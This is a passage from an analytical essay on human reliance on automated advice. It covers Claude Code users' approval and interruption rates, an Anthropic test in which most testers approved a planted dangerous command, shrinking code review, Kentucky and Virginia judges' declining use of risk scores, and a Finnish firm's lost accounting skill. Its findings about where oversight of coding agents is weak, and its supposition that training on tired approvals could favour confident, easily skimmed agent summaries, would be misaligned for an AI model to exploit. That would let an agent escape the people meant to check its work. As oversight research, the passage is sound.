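Interruptions per turn could also rise while interruptions per action fall. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, a prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions and a prompt from an expert to about 12. "Novice" and "expert" here refer to knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. But if turns also grew from 5 to 12 actions as users gained experience with Claude Code, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

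The two trends may also involve different people. The figures are averages for everyone with a given amount of experience, and even users with 750 sessions used manual approval in many of them. If the extra interruptions came mostly from those sessions, the people who switched on automatic approval would not have replaced manual approval with interruptions. Comparing interruption rates with automatic approval on and off would settle this.

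Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts this as a form of oversight. It helps only if Claude Code tends to ask about things it would otherwise get wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

### How many errors manual approval catches

Giving up manual approval matters less if it was catching few errors. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per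 cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

If people who approve actions by hand catch only one dangerous command in seven, those who switch to automatic approval lose little protection. This strengthens Anthropic's case against mandatory approval and weakens the less favourable reading of its usage data, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more by interrupting.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent resembles the decline in monitoring in the flight simulator, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had clicked through 50 requests before seeing it may have been hastier from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic published the result while promoting an automated replacement for manual approval.

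The 97 per cent approval rate is weaker evidence of how careful users are, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99 per cent. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which is more informative. They seem to pay more attention to what the agent intends to do than to each step. This fits the analysis of 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

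Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Checking the plan can prevent a lot of wasted work, but it can't show whether the agent later followed it. The accounts office would have the same problem if the clerk approved a list of suppliers to pay and never compared it with the payments.

### Why experienced users may differ from new ones

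Anthropic did not measure how many errors users missed at each level of experience, so its approval and interruption rates cannot show whether oversight got better or worse.

The figures may not even show that individuals changed. As in the Volvo trial, the more cautious people may have stopped using the tool. If 20 of 100 new users always used automatic approval, the other 80 never did, and 50 of those 80 stopped using the tool, the share of users on automatic approval would rise from 20 to 40 per cent.

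The most experienced users were unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged almost five a day. A programmer who opens the agent twice a day might never come to supervise it in the same way.

Experience also increased with time, since nobody in this group could reach 750 sessions until months after signing up. By then, Anthropic had released better models and changed the product. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33 to 19 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. Users may therefore have given the agent more freedom because it performed better or because they were giving it different tasks. Some of the change may just reflect people discovering a setting that is off by default. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may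 take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions.

Anthropic's internal figures give some support to rational adjustment. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, with Claude judging which tasks were hardest and which had succeeded. Over the same period, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39 per cent, from 5.4 to 3.3. Whether that was proportionate depends on how often the agent still failed. If success rose from 30 to 60 per cent, failures fell by 43 per cent, about as much as interventions. If it rose from 10 to 20 per cent, failures fell by only 11 per cent, much less than interventions.

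Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in people trusting that product with more work. The company is open about many of these limitations, and few outsiders could have obtained the data. But its recommendation against mandatory approval depends on the more favourable reading of the data.

### Code review in a company that doubled its output

Programmers may let an agent run freely because they expect someone to inspect the finished code. That makes code review a more important safeguard, and evidence on how it changes covers a longer period. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues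 can review before someone merges it into the shared version. The developers first used an AI tool called Cursor and later mostly Claude Code.

By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90 per cent of new pull requests as AI-authored.

| Share of pull requests receiving | Earlier | By April 2026 |
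|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it now had 310, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Pull requests without any human review rose from 11 to about 99, and those with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. Colleagues were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on had almost halved.

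The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This looks more like a shortage of time than growing trust in AI. Some of the resulting mistakes would not count as automation bias if, as Jovchevski and colleagues argue, an unreasonable workload can excuse errors. The company also chose to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. An organisation can therefore lose much of its checking through decisions about workload and procedure, even if each reviewer does as much careful work as before.

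There is little sign that reviewers approved AI-authored code with little scrutiny. A study by He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more human comments. They also took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging, though that time may include days when nobody was looking at the code.

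By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents also drew more comments. It suggests that agents may get narrower tasks, which are quicker to review. He's study adjusts for size, which removes part of that difference.

Reviewers may also read AI-authored code differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they spent on each. On average, they ranked writing feedback 0.81 places lower when the code came from an AI. A reviewer who writes fewer comments may therefore still be reading carefully. But the rankings are self-reported and compare two kinds of code, so they don't show whether reviewers' methods changed with experience or whether the methods they use for AI code catch more errors.

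The company's quality figures are only partly reassuring. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. However, lenient reviewers can keep the merge rate high when quality drops, and developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem. With fewer people reading the code, problems could go unnoticed for longer. He and colleagues therefore claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also could not separate the effect of accumulated use on output from that of new models, because use accumulated over the same months that new models were released.

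Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for much of it.

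Among the heaviest users of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any use of AI in the projects, to below 30 per cent. These users' work already received less review than other developers' work in early 2024, so comparing the two groups only in 2026 would have exaggerated the change.

### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

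A shortage of reviewers is relatively easy to fix, because a company can hire more or slow down. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the deeper problem is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at taking over. Supervising an agent requires knowledge of the task, sustained attention and an understanding of what the agent is doing and why. Someone who mostly approves its requests gets little practice in any of these. The lost practice could then lead to even less checking, as in Longterm Wiki's loop.

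As evidence, they cite studies linking sustained use of AI to lost skill and weaker critical thinking, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. They also cite developers who found it mind-numbing to approve an agent's actions, and research in which developers became distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple problems. The developers in Dhanorkar's research also assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

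Lower effort, rather than lost skill, could explain much of this, as it could in the Polish study. These findings don't show whether the same people catch fewer of an agent's errors after months of supervising it, or whether they become worse at programming without it.

Programmers who delegate a lot of work do not necessarily lack skill. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, experts set off the longest chains of actions, and users with at least intermediate expertise achieved verified success in 28 to 33 per cent of sessions, compared with 15 per cent for novices. But many of the experts probably learned their field before they had agents. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who use agents from the beginning may never acquire the skills to supervise them. An organisation could then lose its ability to check the work without any individual getting worse, as with the clerks who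 leave one by one.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a longer plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their argument is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but Claude Code's users do seem to be adapting by scrutinising plans more than individual actions. It is unknown whether they now catch more of the errors that matter.

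Using people's approvals to train later versions of an agent could also make careful supervision even harder. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show it happening. However, 910 of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command, which shows how misleading approvals could be as a training signal.

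## Judges in Kentucky and Virginia: advice that lost its influence

Experienced programmers and many of the drivers left more to their machines than newcomers did. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia, by contrast, seem to have given some weight to a statistical risk score when it was new and less as the years passed, as the fading influence account predicts.

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. An official fills in a form about the defendant's age, record and circumstances, and each answer adds points. The total puts the defendant in a class such as low or high risk, usually with a recommended decision, and the judge then decides. Almost all these tools are checklists of this kind (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). On Virginia's form for nonviolent offenders, being under 30 added 13 points,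 while five or more earlier stays in adult jails or prisons added nine.

The checklist is much simpler than the AI in the other cases, but a more sophisticated tool might not have done much better. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine learning model from similar data, and it ranked defendants by risk about as well as the checklist. The courts used their scores for years and kept records of their decisions, so researchers can look for change over a much longer period than a month of driving.

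### Kentucky after 2011

Kentucky had used some form of risk score since the 1970s, though not consistently. A law passed in February 2011 and implemented that June made the score a mandatory part of the bail decision. For defendants rated low or moderate risk, the default became immediate release without money bail, but judges could still decide otherwise.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examines the results using data on more than one million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their previous habits. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent. They calculate that it would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always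 followed the default.

The 37 points are the distance from 63 to 100 per cent, so on these figures judges made about a ninth of the possible change. However, the brief's graph of the rise is labelled only as Kentucky's pretrial release rate, so 63 per cent may be the starting rate for all defendants. If it is, low- and moderate-risk defendants would have started higher, because judges were presumably more willing to release them than high-risk defendants even before the law. Full compliance would then have added less than 37 points.

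The law had a larger effect on who had to pay bail. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 points in the months after the score became mandatory. If total release rose by only 4 points, most of the people who benefited would otherwise have paid to get out.

Both effects shrank. By the beginning of 2016, at most about 6 points of the initial 13-point rise in release without bail remained. Total release fell faster and, according to Stevenson and Doleac, was below its pre-reform level within a couple of years.

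The score's fading influence cannot fully explain the fall in total release. If judges had merely stopped paying attention to the score, the release rate would have returned to its old level and stayed there. Something else must have pushed it lower, such as a change in the mix of cases or higher bail for the people who still had to pay.

The brief's evidence for the fall is a graph of the statewide release rate by booking date from 2010 to 2015. Such a graph is good evidence of a law's immediate effect, because few other things are likely to change in the same month. It is much weaker evidence of the reasons for a slow decline, since many things can change in three or four years. Comparing Kentucky with a similar state that had no such law would have helped to separate the law's effect from those other changes.

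Judges also varied widely around the state average. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges did so for more than 70 per cent and others almost never did. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports a similar spread, with 15 per cent of judges following release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time and 22 per cent following them more than 70 per cent of the time.

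Stevenson and Doleac describe the median Kentucky judge as overruling the default about two thirds of the time. This rate doesn't show whether judges considered the advice before rejecting it, because a judge who never looked at the score and released 37 per cent of all defendants without bail would have the same rate. The same problem applies to a court finding, cited in Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time. To measure influence, researchers need to know what the judge would have done without the advice.

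### Virginia and the defendants near the cutoff

Virginia's records allow a better estimate of this. In July 2002 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom its sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The legislature wanted judges to divert the lowest-risk 25 per cent to probation or another lighter sentence. When a defendant scored below a cutoff, the judge saw a ticked box on the cover sheet recommending an alternative punishment.

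Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. People this close together should be much alike except for the ticked box, so any sudden difference in their sentences measures the influence of the recommendation:

influence = (share incarcerated just above the cutoff) − (share incarcerated just below it).

The difference was 6 percentage points, and people just below the cutoff also received sentences about 23 per cent shorter. The comparison would be invalid if officials had adjusted scores to get certain defendants below the cutoff. But defendants' age, race, recent convictions and offence did not change abruptly there, which suggests that officials did not do this.

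So the recommendation mattered, though judges followed it in only 44 per cent of the cases where the box was ticked. Total diversion did not rise, going from 34 to 33 per cent in the brief's figures, because judges became harsher with defendants who had no tick. The legislature had intended the score only as a reason for leniency, but judges also treated a missing tick as a reason for severity.

To find out whether this influence lasted, Stevenson and Doleac repeated their comparison for overlapping two-year periods. The difference at the cutoff was largest in fiscal years 2003 and 2004, the first two years of statewide use. It was smaller in 2004 and 2005, and in most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell gradually, from 45–50 per cent in the early years to 35–40 per cent in the later years of a series ending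 in 2017.

The analysis over time comes from the working paper. The journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), also concludes that judges responded to the score but used their discretion heavily, and that there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

Neither measure of the decline is conclusive by itself. An estimate that researchers can't distinguish from zero may still reflect a small effect, especially with only two years of cases. The gap at the cutoff could also have shrunk because judges were using the score more carefully. The worksheets contained the exact number, and a judge who looked it up would see little reason to treat defendants one point either side of the cutoff differently. But if this change in how judges oversaw the score were the only cause, they should have kept diverting low-risk defendants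 about as often as before, and they did not.

The diversion figures also have problems. Those from before July 2002 come from a pilot that used a different form in six of the state's judicial circuits. In July 2004 the state raised the cutoff by three points, which added some riskier people to the low-risk group, although Stevenson and Doleac say this affected few defendants. Judges may also have become stricter with everybody, which would have reduced diversion even if the score kept its influence, but would not by itself have removed the gap at the cutoff. Together, the two measures are reasonable evidence that the score's influence faded.

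The score may have lost influence mainly because prosecutors, rather than judges, stopped paying attention to it. Juries decided about 2 per cent of felony convictions and judges alone about 10 per cent. The rest were guilty pleas, often with a sentence the prosecutor had already negotiated, subject to the judge's approval. Both sides could see the score while they bargained. Officials completed the form for only about 70 per cent of the defendants who seemed eligible, and were less likely to complete it when the lawyers had agreed on a sentence.

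### Habit, novelty or a poor tool

Stevenson explained the change in Kentucky by telling The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways", which describes the change more than it explains it. If habit were the cause, newer judges should respond more to the score, since they have had less time to form habits. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust link between experience and responsiveness among Virginia's judges. New judges may still learn habits from their colleagues, and prosecutors who expect a certain sentence may encourage those habits.

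One of the two explanations Stevenson and Doleac offer for the decline in Virginia is that the score attracted attention because it was new, and that training sessions reminded judges to use it. This fits the timing well, since the score's influence began to shrink soon after the first two years.

They also suggest that judges tried the score and didn't find it useful. This would be a rational adjustment, in which people rely less on a system because they have found little reason to trust it. But judges had little time to learn how good the score was. It was designed to predict a new felony conviction within three years, and for the first defendants sentenced with its help, in July 2002, that period did not end until July 2005. The decline had already begun by then. Judges would have heard about some earlier reconvictions, but only 12 to 16 per cent of nonviolent offenders had one within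 three years of sentencing, so a single judge would have seen few.

The score had some predictive value. Among defendants who stayed out of custody, those in the riskiest tenth were about 14 percentage points more likely to be reconvicted than those in the safest tenth. But the score explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in who reoffended, and Stevenson and Doleac cannot say how much it added to what judges already knew. One Virginia judge said of the tool, "I also don't go to psychics". Judges who dismissed it probably compared it with their own impression of the defendant rather than with what happened later.

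Stevenson and Doleac used their machine learning model to test whether judges were correcting the official score's mistakes. If they were, their departures from the score should have followed information about risk that it had missed. Stevenson and Doleac found no connection between the model's predictions and the decision to depart, so the result gives no support to the idea that judges were improving the predictions. However, the model used mostly the same kinds of records as the score, so it could not represent everything a judge might notice in court.

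### Aims that the score left out

Judges may have had a goal other than accurate prediction. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence. Young people reoffend more, so following a tool that predicts reoffending would mean locking more of them up. Courts have traditionally been more lenient with the young because they consider them less to blame.

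The score still made judges somewhat harsher towards young defendants, whose chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the score, it rose by 15 points. Judges were also more lenient towards women and people without jobs. These decisions don't look careless, since a judge who thinks youth calls for mercy has a good reason to disregard a score that counts it in favour of prison.

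But conflicting aims explain why judges departed from the score better than they explain why its influence declined. Judges already thought young defendants less culpable before the score was introduced, and presumably continued to think so. The conflict could cause a decline only if judges took time to notice it, for instance by gradually realising how much the score depended on age. In that case, the score's influence should have declined more steeply for younger defendants than for older ones, which could be tested by comparing the two groups.

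### Which mistakes a judge hears about

Judges in both states depend on politics to keep their jobs. Kentucky's circuit judges stand for election every eight years, and Virginia's legislature decides after eight years whether to reappoint a judge. As Stevenson and Doleac point out, voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits another crime, but they may not notice when she locks up someone harmless.

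This difference affects what judges learn as well as what they fear. Suppose 100 low-risk defendants come before a judge and 10 of them would commit a crime if released. If she follows advice to release all 100, she will probably hear about the 10. If she detains all 100, she makes 90 mistakes and hears about none of them. She therefore learns from experience that following the advice causes trouble and that rejecting it is safe. The clerk in the accounts office learns the opposite, because her hidden mistakes are the payments she wrongly approved on the software's advice.

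The same kind of learning from incomplete evidence could thus increase reliance on advice in one workplace and reduce it in another. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that as releases rose in Kentucky, so did missed court dates and crimes before trial, which gave judges bad outcomes to learn from. If the advice lost influence because judges learned from these outcomes, they should have moved away from the default soonest after a defendant they had released was arrested again. Researchers could check this in court records.

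New Jersey is a possible contrast. Its governor appoints the judges, and jail populations there fell sharply after a reform that included a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac note that two successive governors supported the reform, so its judges had less reason to fear being lenient. But the reform changed the bail system in many ways at once, so the fall is weak evidence of how closely judges followed the score.

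Fear of blame can also make a score more influential. In 2001 Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Yet people convicted of rape then became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24 per cent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score gave judges some protection, because they could point to it if a lenient sentence turned out badly. Several judges had told them this. The nonviolent score should have offered similar protection, but it did not increase leniency overall. Perhaps judges value this protection mainly when they expect public anger. Stevenson and Doleac's year-by-year comparison ends in 2006, too early to show whether the effect lasted.

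### The effort of saying no

Changes in Virginia's law don't seem to explain the decline. Apart from the scores, Stevenson and Doleac found only trivial changes to sentencing practice between fiscal years 2000 and 2004. A later revision of the nonviolent form removed questions about employment and marital status, with no detectable effect on sentences.

From 2009, the state put more pressure on judges to follow its sentencing guidelines, as legislators formally considered compliance when deciding whether to reappoint them. But a judge could comply without following the risk score. The guidelines recommended a range of sentences, and a low score only added diversion as another option. A judge who ignored the recommendation for diversion and chose a sentence within the ordinary range still complied and didn't have to explain why. Judges had to give written reasons only if they went outside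 all the options the guidelines allowed.

Compliance with the guidelines has stayed at around 80 per cent since fiscal year 2000. The same courts therefore kept following advice that took effort to reject, while advice they could ignore without explanation lost influence. The comparison is imperfect, because staying within a range of sentences is easier than following one specific recommendation to divert. But it suggests that an organisation's rules can matter more than how long its staff have used a system.

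Judges may take little notice of a score they are free to ignore. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researcher Dasha Pruss describes interviews with 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in Pennsylvania about a tool meant to identify candidates for alternative sentences. Judges routinely ignored its recommendations and called it "worthless" and "a waste of time". Some people did not know that their courtrooms were supposed to be using it. This is evidence of resistance, but not necessarily of fading influence, since the judges may never have paid attention to the tool.

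Heavy workloads do not seem to be enough to make judges rely on scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how judges' concerns about legitimacy shape their use of scores before trial, describes large urban courts where judges have huge caseloads and little time or information. In the accounts office, a long queue encourages staff to accept the software's recommendation because that is the quickest way to finish an invoice. A judge who has set bail thousands of times can decide just as quickly without the score, so being short of time gives her no particular reason to consult it.

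### Offices where staff rarely depart from the score

In some public offices, staff almost always accept a scoring system's recommendations. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the danger that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again, and they seldom change its result. Polish job centres formerly used a questionnaire and a computer program to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get, and staff rarely changed the result, although they could. American immigration officers have been similarly reluctant to release people whom their tool recommended detaining.

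A low override rate at one date cannot show how an office got there, so it is not enough to place these offices in the Dependence or Lock-in stages of Longterm Wiki's scheme, where override rates are below 8 and 2 per cent respectively. Police officers who change one score in 20 after ten years may have changed one in four at the start and grown dependent since, or may have changed one in 20 from the first week. Only a series of rates starting when the office introduced the system could show which.

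These workers also differ from judges in ways that could have kept overrides low from the first day. Police officers, job centre staff and immigration officers answer to superiors, while judges have the authority to decide for themselves. Who gets blamed may matter as well. A police officer who lowers a woman's risk score will be in serious trouble if her partner attacks her again, but if he accepts the score, he can say he followed procedure. In Kentucky, following the score meant releasing people, and voters would still blame the judge if a release went wrong.

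Doctors can also lose interest in advice, particularly when a system interrupts them often. This tendency to respond less to warnings as they keep coming is called alert fatigue. The Canadian endoscopists who ignored the AI's false alarms or switched it off may be an example. A false alarm during a colonoscopy takes a moment of the doctor's attention and is usually obvious straight away. She therefore gets regular evidence that ignoring alerts is safe, but no such evidence when ignoring one makes her miss a growth.

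On this evidence, advice seems most likely to lose influence where people can decide quickly without it and reject it without explanation, especially if they hear more about mistakes from following it than about mistakes from ignoring it. It can also lose influence where people are independent enough to pursue aims that the system leaves out. Reliance is more likely to grow where the system does work that people would otherwise have to do and where its errors stay hidden.

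Stevenson and Doleac conclude that a risk score is unlikely to change what judges do unless departing from it carries a meaningful penalty. A court could impose one by requiring written reasons whenever a judge rejects a recommendation to release. But judges who are short of time might then accept the recommendation just to avoid the writing, even when they would have been right to reject it.

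## An accounting firm that found its skill gone when the software was withdrawn

Accountants at a Finnish firm relied on software for years to do one of their hardest tasks. When managers withdrew it in 2015, the accountants could no longer do the task properly themselves. A Kentucky judge who lost her risk score, by contrast, could still set bail because she had always made the decision herself.

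*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews and a model of how the firm lost the skill. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million, and it does the accounts of many other companies. In November 2016 the researchers were asking staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with work the software used to do. By September 2020 the researchers had conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm, two at the company that sold the software and one at a national association of accounting firms.

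### What the software did

The task was fixed asset management, which means tracking depreciation, the yearly loss in value of a company's machines, buildings and vehicles. Depreciation is hard to manage in Finland because a company's accounts and its tax report can treat the same asset differently.

Suppose a machine costs 100,000. The company's accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, while the tax rules allow a deduction of 25 per cent of the remaining value each year. After two years the accounts show depreciation of 20,000 and the tax reports show 43,750. Someone has to record the difference of 23,750, or the figures stop matching. With hundreds of assets, the cause can be very hard to find several years later.

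Before 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought specialised software. An accountant entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the depreciation, recorded the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. If the tax office had a question about a report, the software had often already prepared the answer. The accountants could also press a key to see how it had handled an item, but they rarely did.

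### The withdrawal, the errors and the recovery

In 2015 senior managers replaced the firm's accounting software with a single system. They wanted a standard platform and had no complaint about the fixed-asset software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

The accountants had asked for some features in the new system, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old software did. The old software had recorded the depreciation differences, but according to one accountant, the people planning the change left this out as a "luxury feature" without realising what it was.

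Accounts differ on how the errors were discovered. In the 2018 report, the accountants noticed that balance sheets did not match, because nobody had recorded the differences for two years. In the 2023 paper, the tax agency and clients started asking about mismatches some months after the change. Rinta-Kahila writes in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that a client found errors in the manual reports. All three could describe parts of the same episode, but if outsiders had to point out the errors, the firm's own checks had failed.

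The reports also differ on how long the firm had used the software. The earlier one gives over a decade, and the later one gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. Seven years is probably right, because the later report draws on more interviews and links the purchase to a specific change of accounting system.

The firm hired consultants from the software's vendor to trace the missing differences and produce correct tax reports. Meanwhile, the accountants studied the tax rules and the old software's manual. They could still open old client records in the software, and they extracted spreadsheets from it to work out how it had made its calculations. They also asked colleagues in other departments for help and wrote manuals of their own. Managers organised workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The firm later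 tried again to automate some of the repetitive work.

During the recovery, one accountant who had mainly done general accounting spent most of her time on fixed assets, and she disliked the change. Her manager was frustrated that the firm had withdrawn the software without an equivalent replacement, but he also thought it might be good for staff to have to understand the work again.

### How reliance could erode skill

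Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use a causal-loop diagram to explain what happened. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, with a plus sign if the two change in the same direction and a minus sign if they change in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minus signs restrains a change, because the effect comes back reversed, while a loop with an even number reinforces it.

| Loop | Path | Effect |
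|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Burden of the task → (+) engagement → (+) skill → (−) burden | Restrains |
| Reliance | Burden → (+) reliance on software → (−) burden | Restrains |
| Individual skill erosion | Reliance → (+) worker's complacency → (−) engagement → (+) skill → (−) burden → (+) reliance | Reinforces |
| Organisational skill erosion | Reliance → (+) firm's performance → (+) managers' complacency → (−) enforcement of training → (+) engagement → (+) skill → (−) burden → (+) reliance | Reinforces |

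Engagement here means being aware of what the task involves, keeping professional knowledge up to date, and assessing the output. People can make a burdensome task easier through practice (the mindfulness loop) or software (the reliance loop). Because software helps at once and practice works slowly, they tend to choose the software. Reliance then makes workers complacent directly, and makes managers complacent by improving the firm's results.

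Suppose an accountant has used the software for five years. When a client buys 40 machines, she enters the prices and the software calculates the depreciation, which saves her two days. She does not look at how it does this, so she becomes less aware of what the task involves.

In the second week she attends a training session on a change in tax law. The vendor has already updated the software, so she answers emails instead of listening. In the third week she sends off the tax reports without checking them, and when the tax office asks about one, she copies the software's reply. In the fourth week her manager notices that she is handling more clients than last year without complaints, and sees no reason to ask what she learned from the training. A month later she understands the reports slightly less, which makes them harder for her to check and gives her another reason to trust them.

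Accountants at the firm described similar behaviour. One recalled often tuning out during internal training, and another said she had copied the software's text into replies to the tax office.

Practice could have limited this decline. If the accountant had worked out one client's depreciation by hand each month, she would have stayed familiar with the task and found it easier. The firm could have required this, and professional standards could have put pressure on it to do so. The software's explanations could also have helped, but only if people read them. The researchers think that merely having explanations available also reassured the accountants and encouraged them to rely on the software.

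The model's least convincing claim is that losing skill in turn increases reliance. While the software worked, losing the skill hardly affected the accountants, so the task did not feel any harder. They were also already relying on the software for nearly everything, which left little room for reliance to grow. Interviewees did find it difficult to assess reports without understanding the process, and this could lead to greater reliance. But the interviews more strongly support the claim that reliance led to lost skill than the claim that each reinforced the other.

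### How the firm lost more than its accountants did

Two of the four people most directly affected, Amy and Mary (all names are pseudonyms), joined the department around the time the software arrived. According to the first report, Amy had never managed fixed assets without it, so she had little skill to lose. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on generative AI, calls failing to acquire basic skills "never-skilling", as distinct from losing them.

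The firm tried to preserve its knowledge by making one accountant the "key user", who had to attend outside training and pass on what they learned. It encouraged the other accountants to attend but did not require it, and never tested their knowledge of fixed assets. This saved time but concentrated the expertise in one person. The key user disliked the decision to withdraw the software and left soon afterwards.

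This resembles the staffing argument for staged decline, in which recovery suddenly becomes much harder when the last expert leaves. But the expert at this firm left because the software was withdrawn, when the firm most needed help. The timing did not depend on how many years the firm had used the software.

Managers also believed that the accountants still had the skill, though nobody had checked for years. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed assets well, was surprised when accountants could explain figures in a tax report only by saying that they came from the software. When staff asked for the missing functions to be added to the new system, managers replied that accountants should be able to do the work themselves. In Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila describes the same expectation, that anyone employed as a fixed-asset accountant could manage without the system.

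### Why nobody noticed

While the software worked, an expert and a novice could produce identical reports. Managers could see that the work was faster and clients were satisfied, but they could not tell from this what the accountants could do unaided.

The software had also removed an older source of information, the tax office's questions. Before 2008, errors and unclear entries often led to such questions, which the accountants had to understand in order to answer. The software prevented most of these errors and supplied answers to many of the remaining questions. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, called the system "too perfect" in an interview for *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* (Athow, 2025).

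The accountants may not have been showing much automation bias in the usual sense. The software almost never made a mistake, so under the simple cost rule its reports may not have been worth checking. The firm could have followed that rule for seven years and still ended up unable to do the work.

### The strength of the evidence

Nobody tested the accountants' skill before they started using the software, while they used it or after they lost it. The Polish colonoscopy study at least had data on unaided performance from before the AI was introduced. Here, the evidence of decline comes mainly from people's memories, and only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves.

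Discovering the errors may have changed those memories, since people who have just found a serious problem may remember being more careless than they were. In the earlier interviews, the researchers avoided mentioning skill erosion until the interviewees did. But some of the planned questions for the final round were more leading, including one about why the software had reduced the accountants' ability to handle complex cases. The evidence about the recovery is better, because the interviews began while the accountants were still struggling.

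A badly planned system change could also explain some of the trouble. Even an expert might fail to record depreciation differences if she assumed the new system was doing it. But this does not explain why the accountants still needed consultants and extensive training once they knew about the problem. Lower effort could explain the Polish doctors' results, but it is a poor explanation here because the accountants were working hard to do the task and did not know how.

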